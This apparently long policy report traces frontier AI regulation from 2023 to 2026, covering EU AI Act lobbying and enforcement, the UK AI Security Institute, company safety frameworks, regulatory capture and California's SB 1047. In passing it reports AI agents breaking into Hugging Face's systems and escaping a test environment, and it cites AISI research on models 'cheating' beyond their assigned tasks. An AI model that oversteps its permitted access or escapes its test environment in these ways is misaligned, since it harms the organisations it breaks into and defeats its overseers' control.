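Companies also tried to influence the law. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered in 2023 up to mid-October. Two-thirds were with companies and trade associations, and about a tenth were with civil society. The busiest month was March, when the duties for general-purpose AI were under discussion. At the Commission, 84 of the 97 meetings that senior officials held on AI were with industry. These counts show access but don't prove that the meetings changed anyone's mind. The position papers that the group obtained from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests are better evidence of influence, because readers can compare them with the law that followed.

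Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when a customer put them to a high-risk use. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not placed on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. In August 2023, the United States government also suggested that the experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

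Some of the strongest resistance came from inside the EU. France hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up founded that spring, would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a founding adviser to Mistral, wrote that Parliament's provisions would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs. By late autumn France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue.

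Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of negotiations according to Gstrein and colleagues. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it in May.

The outcome was mixed, though *Byte by byte* had declared the Act toothless before the settlement. Developers of all general-purpose models got binding duties, which three of the largest member states had resisted, and the duty to summarise training data remained despite the companies' objections. The companies did better on outside checks. In October 2023 negotiators had considered regular vetting by independent auditors for the most advanced models, but the final list of duties contains no such audit. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are released on the market",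 which is close to what Microsoft had asked for. It is impossible to tell whether Microsoft's paper had any influence, since governments with AI companies of their own wanted the same thing.

### What developers must do

The final Act drops the term "foundation model" and defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many other products. It sets two layers of duties for these models.

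Every developer of such a model (the Act says "provider") must:

- keep technical documentation;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to comply with the Act themselves;
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The duty to share information with other companies solves the supply-chain problem Zenner described, since SAP can now get the information it needs from OpenAI. A developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence has only the copyright and training-summary duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

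Systemic risk means a risk specific to the most powerful models that can spread at scale through everything built on them, with effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Before the text was final, people disagreed about which companies and models this definition would cover. The think tank The Future Society expected about ten companies in the top category, while Zenner guessed in 2023 that it would include eleven models, ranging from GPT-4 to an image generator. The presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this category settles most such disagreements. The threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which suggests that later rounds of training count as well as the main run.

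Both open and closed models above the threshold fall under the second layer, the four duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and security. The evaluation must include red-teaming, and developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists the dangers that developers have to address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences, harmful manipulation and AI that acts outside human control.

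These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### A code in place of standards

The second-layer duties don't specify how much testing is enough. In EU product law, such details are set in harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. No such standards existed for general-purpose models, so the legislature told the AI Office to organise the drafting of a code of practice for use until they did.

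Independent experts led the drafting of the code, with nearly a thousand organisations and individuals taking part. It was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), signatories commit to reassessing a model's risks after a serious incident, reporting cyber incidents, and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. These commitments make risk assessment a continuing obligation, so a developer whose model behaves unexpectedly in use has to revisit its assessment and can't rely on the results from launch.

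More than twenty companies signed, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined. xAI signed the safety chapter alone.

Because the duties bind every developer, signing the code changes only how a company proves compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to comply, so a signatory can show the AI Office that it meets the law by following the code. Meta has to show compliance by other means on every point, and xAI has to do so on transparency and copyright. Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, the code is a way to meet duties set by statute.

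It is also easier to revise than a statute, which Uuk counts among its main advantages. Critics question whether a voluntary document can be relied on so heavily, and concerns about who writes it extend to the standards meant to replace it. One participant in European standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominate the work because they can pay for staff and consultants to attend, and that consultants need not disclose their clients. This is a single anonymous account from 2023, but the weakness it describes is plausible, since most non-profit groups can't spare someone for several hours of committee work a week.

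### The 2026 Omnibus

The other half of the AI Act shows what happens when standards come late and nothing stands in for them. The requirements for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on the 27th, six days before that deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable:

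- 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, a delay of 16 months;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The recitals, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose, attribute the delay to the late arrival of harmonised standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards won't automatically postpone them.

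The duties on general-purpose models kept their timetable, probably in part because the code gave developers a recognised way to comply while the standards were missing. It is hard to say how much the code mattered, because the two regimes also differ in who enforces them. A single office in Brussels enforces the rules on general-purpose models, whereas the high-risk rules depend largely on authorities in every member state, many of which were not ready.

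The Omnibus also added prohibitions, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. These rules also address products with no fixed purpose, since many general image tools could produce both. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company may not sell a system if such output is its intended purpose, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such output without significant technical changes. The legality of a general tool therefore depends on the quality of its safeguards, such as cleaned training data and output filters, and not on capability alone. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes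 amid gender violence pushback*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models during their first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures, and restrict, withdraw or recall models on the EU market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission gained these powers within weeks of OpenAI's agents breaking into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

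The AI Office used its power to request information almost at once. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

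Sources disagree on whether a company could be fined for ignoring one of these letters. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm note, treats the letters as legally binding and says a company that ignores one risks a fine. Euractiv agrees that companies have to answer, but reports that the Commission would send a second request before it could fine anyone for not answering. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which fits Euractiv's account better. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model and then move to corrective measures.

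The first difficulty with the incident-reporting duty arose in September. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a code-sharing service for programmers. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but does not make clear how severe an incident has to be. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable and that future incidents may not be. The Commission did learn of OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer incidents before the public did, partly because the companies chose to brief it.

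A more basic dispute is whether the Act covers models still in testing, as the models in these incidents were. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier later said that the Commission can act against any developer from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replies that the Act is product legislation in which "placing on the market" is a central concept, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. Four members of Parliament, including Benifei, go further and say that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

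The text offers support for both sides. The Commission's reading is strongest when the developer goes on to sell the model, because the risk assessment would then have to cover the model's development. If the model never leaves the company, the exclusion for research and development seems to apply, and the Commission's reading is at its weakest. No court has ruled on this yet.

A request for information is a preliminary step that may or may not lead to an investigation, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) went further than the known facts when it described the EU in October as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Press and law-firm accounts up to early December describe no fine, recall or restriction of a general-purpose model. On 2 December, when the ban on sexual deepfakes began to apply, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services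 Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about apps that produce them.

The AI Office has about 125 staff. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 in late July, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, which has opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from companies that build on others' models. The Commission is setting up secure environments to test advanced models so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers report, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But it still needs access to the models, and The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders. An EU official thought this could happen again, and admitted that the EU might hesitate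 to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

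## Government evaluators and technical standards as steps towards law, 2023 to 2026

The EU gave its AI Office legal powers first and is still building the capacity to use them. By contrast, the United Kingdom has had a government body testing frontier models since 2023, often before their release, but no law requires companies to give it access.

### What a test adds to a legal duty

If a statute only requires developers to manage severe risk, a regulator who suspects a breach has to prove that the risk was severe and that the company handled it badly. Proving the first requires a measurement of what the model can do. Proving the second requires a standard, an agreed description of good practice to compare with the company's conduct. Without the measurement and the standard, the judge has to decide the case by choosing which expert witness to believe.

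Measurement is difficult because a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries. Evaluators use the term elicitation for giving a model tools, better prompts or extra training to draw out abilities that a casual user would never see. Schuett and colleagues point out that elicitation can raise measured capabilities significantly, and that the best technique differs between models. A company that wants a low score on a test for dangerous skills can therefore get one by putting little effort into elicitation, and still report the result truthfully.

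The best-known standards, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and the international guidance ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), describe how an organisation should find and manage the risks of AI. Both are voluntary and apply to AI of every kind. Neither specifies how much elicitation a test for knowledge of biological weapons requires, or what score should stop a release, so a developer can follow either document faithfully and still choose its own limits.

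### How specific each level of law should be

Schuett and colleagues argued in 2024 that writing most safety practices into law would be premature, and offered a way to decide case by case. They distinguish three levels: legislation, regulation by an agency, and voluntary standards. Each level fills in the one above, so a standard is normally more detailed than a statute.

For each requirement, policymakers should first ask how much detail is wise at any level. The answer depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour reduces it, how much legal certainty companies need, and how far companies' interests diverge from the public's. Policymakers should then ask who should supply the detail. The best candidate has the expertise, can update the text quickly and has no strong reason to weaken it. If industry dominates a standards body, a regulator can still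 let that body draft the standard but keep the power to decide whether following it counts as obeying the law.

The paper applies these questions to nine safety practices from a list that the UK government published in 2023. It concludes that a duty to evaluate models should be abstract at all three levels, even in technical standards, because best practice did not yet exist and companies knew better than any official how to get the most out of their own models. A duty to report information should be quite specific, because officials know roughly what to ask for, many developers already publish standard summaries of their models, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold the rest. The wording below is invented but follows that reasoning.

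| Level | Duty to evaluate | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Developers must use adequate methods to test what their models can do | Developers must give the regulator information about their models, safeguards and incidents |
| Regulation | Tests must cover certain types of dangerous capability, involve independent third parties and inform the decision to release | A list of the items to report, with a form and deadlines |
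| Voluntary standard | Good practice in general terms, with no fixed protocol | Little needed, since the regulator can write the questions itself |

Governments have some of the expertise needed to protect model weights. AI security is a young field, but national security agencies know a great deal about keeping secrets from foreign states.

Schuett and colleagues expect the abstract duties to become specific rules as knowledge improves, though regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules but shifted towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and were a heavy burden on operators. But those regulators had started out knowing more than the industry, since the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry.

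If the law states the duty to evaluate only in abstract terms, the regulator has to judge whether a developer's tests were half-hearted. The paper therefore proposes close oversight. Before deployment, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might also work permanently in developers' offices. A government that takes this advice needs its own testers. The paper described evaluation as "more art than science" in mid-2024. Evaluators have since had two more years of practice, and parts of the duty may now be ready for firmer rules.

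### The evaluators in London and Washington

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. At the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute for testing. But a House of Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to publicly name any company that refused access, according to a statement on Wired-Gov.

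AISI's access to models later improved. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* describes voluntary agreements under which AISI gets access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in August 2026 that no other country outside the United States had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. ITPro's *Reports* notes that Australia has copied the voluntary approach with its own institute.

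Britain's access to new models for testing depended on the US government as well as on the companies. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States, including AISI, from examining the newest models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* dates the announcement that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to 12 October. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that this followed work with both the developers and the US government. A British statute could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't override an American order. In a dispute like this one, British customers would probably have to go without the model.

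The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its agreements with five developers are voluntary too, as is the 30-day government examination requested in Executive Order 14409. The center cannot itself compel a company to provide a model, although bills in Congress would establish it in statute. But a company may find it harder to refuse the government that controls its exports than to refuse a foreign institute, so the American arrangement is probably less voluntary than the British one.

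AISI has published research on behaviour it calls cheating, in which a model does something outside its assigned task or something the rules expressly forbid. The results suggest that as models improve, their cheating could become harder to detect and do more damage, particularly in cybersecurity. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) lists such behaviour among the reasons people in industry, universities and politics have called for slower development. The research has thus helped to put the problem on the agenda, but it has not triggered any legal duty, because Britain has no frontier AI statute under which a bad result could do so. In the United States, the tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, so Americans outside government learn even less from them.

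The government has been open about this limited role. In April 2026 an MP asked whether it should require independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered in writing that the UK prefers to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI's job is to build an evidence base for government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

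### Britain's missing frontier AI bill

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Later that year, while officials were drafting a bill, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, published *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which argued that a narrow first bill should aim to build regulatory capacity and improve scientific understanding of frontier AI's risks to public safety. It also advised the government to resist calls to turn the AI Safety Institute into a regulator, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. Keeping the two roles separate has a practical advantage, because a company may share more with scientists who can't fine it. But another body would then need enforcement powers,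 and the bill that might have given them to one never appeared.

In October 2025 a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the public consultation on the bill had reportedly slipped into the following year. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In published evidence to the same committee, the minister for AI said the government believed the state should first build its own capability, mainly through AISI, and then regulate quickly where things go wrong, because static rules may not suit where the technology is heading.

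Schuett and colleagues also recommended building capacity urgently, but alongside broad legal duties for the new experts to enforce. Britain has some of the experts but has not enacted any of the duties. Existing regulators fill part of the gap. At least 13 have remits that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), but none is dedicated to it. The data protection regulator can ask what a chatbot does with personal information, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release.

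In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which put the policy under strain. Narayan told Reuters that ministers would look at compulsory testing if, as ITPro quotes him, "it feels like regulation might be a way that helps us do that". Companies and campaigners can't tell from this condition what would have to happen before the government acted.

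The UK government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, along with a single regulator. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, written that month, also reported no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

In September, Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or subvert the human authorities in charge. The ban therefore depends on abilities that only testing would reveal. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such a system. Mondaq gave it little chance of passing, because private members' bills seldom pass without government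 backing.

Narayan went somewhat further on 12 October, in the speech that announced the resumed testing. He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and was considering amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident, and not on the company whose model caused it.

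By late November a second parliamentary committee had asked for legislation, in much more detail than the first. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including no statutory power to access models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, and no definition of unacceptable harm. The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the result. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service.

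This answers most of the questions that earlier British proposals had left open, including what happens after a failure. It doesn't supply the tests, though AISI would be better placed to write them than any official was in 2023. A select committee can only make recommendations, and this one asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session, so a law would not be in force soon even if the government were willing.

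### From a company's framework to a legal duty

Companies' own safety frameworks have moved further towards becoming law than government evaluations have. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first developed the idea of these frameworks. A typical framework includes a promise to pause development or deployment if the necessary safeguards aren't ready.

Anthropic adopted such a policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. The UK government asked developers to set out their policies before the Bletchley summit. After the Seoul commitments of May 2024, Schuett and colleagues thought a statute could already be at least as specific as those commitments. Several American states now require developers to publish a policy. At each step lawmakers asked for something the leading companies already did or had said they would do, which kept the cost of compliance down and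 made the requirements awkward to oppose.

The promise to pause development demands the most of a company, and it has proved the least durable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

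Anthropic has a case, because a careful company that stops while less careful ones carry on may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer, and a pledge it no longer intends to keep would mislead the public. But the first reason is also the best argument against relying on such pledges. If a company will not pause because its rivals will not, no single company's promise can fix that, however sincere. A law could at least remove the problem among the companies it binds.

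If a statute requires developers to follow their published frameworks, a company that ignores its own pledge breaks the law. But the company can still avoid the obligation by deleting the pledge first, unless the statute sets minimum contents for frameworks or lets a regulator reject weak ones.

### Industry influence on the rules

The companies that would have to comply hold most of the expertise needed to set minimum contents. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek help from those who know more, and that the dominant technology companies providing that help "are not disinterested". A House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, as the Society for Computers and Law reported.

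People use the term "capture" loosely. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define it as industry influence on policymakers that results in a policy against the public interest. This definition excludes lobbying that leads to a good rule and bad rules that officials came up with themselves.

They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, mostly from American universities, research groups and think tanks, and recruited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The experts most often identified steering which problems get attention as a channel of influence, in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information that officials receive in nine. Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. In the classic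 theory of capture, the concern is instead that big companies will welcome strict rules because they keep out small competitors.

Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most, so the counts reflect what informed outsiders suspected rather than how well each channel worked.

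When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone may comment, and a company could try to overwhelm officials with technical material that suits it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines this channel using 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests concerning AI. The researchers excluded mass-campaign letters and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the models' performance against comments they had annotated by hand.

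In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. All types of organisation commonly cited their own work, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations, and 13 of those were civil society groups. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

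Citation counts don't measure persuasion, and a company's engineers can describe how their model behaves without citing anyone. Few of the proposals had become rules, so the researchers could not test whether the comments changed anything. Earlier research they review on other fields of regulation found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. The channel of influence that Wei's experts mentioned most often was deciding which problems get attention, and much of that happens before an agency asks for comments.

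The usual reply to this is that regulators need the companies. Wei and colleagues agree that industry participation is essential, especially where it gives officials technical knowledge and a view of what is coming. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and doubts that the companies are the main danger. It argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, while teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have incomes to protect from AI and could capture a central regulator just as well. The claim about technology firms' lobbying fits what Wei's experts said about strict rules, but it doesn't address their main fear, which was that rules would be weak.

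Excluding the companies would produce worse rules, but it doesn't follow that officials should depend on them. The Tony Blair Institute's report shows how hard it is to consult the companies without depending on them. Academics from Oxford and Cambridge helped to write it, but people from Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI also contributed to its development, and it recommended against giving the government's own testers regulatory powers. That advice may have been sound, and there is no evidence that it came from the companies. But a minister who wanted a second opinion would have found few people with comparable knowledge and no stake in the answer.

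Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding that doesn't come from the industry. AISI is Britain's closest equivalent. It can tell ministers what a model did in a test without relying on the developer's account. But its work depends on the companies' cooperation and on skilled staff. It has to compete for those staff with developers, which can pay much higher salaries, as Schuett and colleagues observe.

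## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024, before the British government had produced one. The bill would have required the largest developers to have safety frameworks and yearly outside audits, and would have let the state sue a developer that took too little care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

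### How the bill got through both houses

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. His office named three in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk eight months before the bill was introduced.

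No focusing event preceded SB 1047. Ari Kagan, co-founder of a company that makes AI tools, told lawmakers in July that the bill was needed to prevent an AI disaster like Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, LAist reported. Legislators had to rely largely on experts to judge the danger, and the experts disagreed.

The bill still passed its early votes easily. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records a 9–0 vote in a Senate committee in April, and Open States also lists a 5–0 vote in another on 16 May. Each committee's two Republicans did not vote. Opposition grew over the summer. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 30–9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

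### Who and what the final text covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that no existing model had reached the cost threshold. A company that fine-tuned a covered model also counted as a developer under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

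*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out a gap in this definition, which apparently counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above the threshold. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25, the bill would probably not have covered the model, even though the total would be well over 10^26.

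Before training a model, a developer had to secure its systems against theft and misuse, build the capability for a full shutdown, and adopt a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a copy, with redactions only for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and public safety, and the attorney general could demand the full version.

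SB 1047 would have required a developer, before releasing a model, to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The ban would therefore also have covered a laboratory that never sold its best model.

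Critical harm meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious crime for a person;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

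### Standard, checks and penalties

The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the standard that courts use in negligence cases, rather than setting a test score that a model had to stay below. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. This comparison would have given each company a reason not to weaken its protocol alone, though it would have been little use if all of them had weakened theirs.

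From January 2026, the bill would have required an independent auditor, with access to unredacted documents, to check each developer's compliance every year. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about safety incidents, including the theft of model weights or a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported violations to the attorney general or the state's labour commissioner. They could have reported an unreasonable risk from any AI model, even if their employer had broken no law.

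If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A developer that only skipped its audit did not face this penalty, but the attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply.

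The Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, would have updated the compute thresholds and written binding rules for auditors, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and it included plans for a public cloud cluster called CalCompute for researchers and start-ups.

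### The August amendments

The bill that passed was milder than the version that reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described the committee's amendments as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to Silicon Valley. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists several of them, and Anthropic's letter to Newsom (2024) explains the objections behind others.

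| Before | After | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for lying to the state under oath | Civil penalties only | Prosecutors might misuse criminal penalties |
| A new Frontier Model Division to issue guidance | Some of its functions go to the Government Operations Agency | Detailed official guidance was too rigid for such a young science |
| "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" | Companies wanted a standard that courts already knew |
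| Broad enforcement before any harm | Much narrower enforcement, though court orders remain available | The state might penalise companies over unsettled technical questions |
| No minimum cost for fine-tuned models | A $10 million minimum | Small firms and open-source developers might inherit a large developer's duties |

The change to reasonable care probably mattered most. A developer can show that it tested a model competently much more easily than it can give assurance about what other people will do with the model for years afterwards.

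The concessions won over few of the bill's opponents. Anthropic moved from "support if amended" to a cautious endorsement. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter on 21 August, after the changes. The next day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto, calling the requirements premature and duplicative of federal efforts.

### The case for the bill

Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch" measure that would write into law what the largest companies had already promised. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it. Hinton argued that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, had foreseen how far AI would progress, and that its risks called for "legislation with real teeth". Two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's opposition to the bill and its approach to safety, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize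 OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

Among developers, Anthropic gave the most detailed assessment of the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. He thought the bill's main benefit was that it would make companies be honest about their safety protocols. Some companies had no protocol, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. Liability would also depend partly on the quality of a company's protocol, which would reward companies for finding out what prevents a catastrophe.

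Amodei still worried that the rules for auditors could bring back the rigid guidance that the amendments had removed, and that the attorney general could go to court before any harm occurred. The amended bill also kept the cloud providers' duties, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the broad whistleblower protections, despite Anthropic's objections. Amodei attributed much of the opposition to the bill's supporters, who he thought had given too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late in the process.

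Wiener's office claimed that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" for the bill, but its statement included no poll figures or questions. Few voters will have read such a bill, so the description in the question can decide the answer. People may well respond differently to a description of safety tests to prevent a catastrophe than to one of state officials suing start-ups. The statement did include figures from a survey of AI researchers, 70 percent of whom wanted AI research to prioritise safety more, but that survey was about the field's priorities and did not measure support for SB 1047.

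### The case against it

OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because weapons risks are a matter of national security. It also argued that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts, and that differing state laws would slow innovation. OpenAI cited Biden's executive order as evidence of federal progress, but the order stayed in force for only five more months. Wiener agreed that Congress would have been the better place for such a law, and told reporters that he probably would not have proposed the bill if Congress had acted.

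Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns. Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

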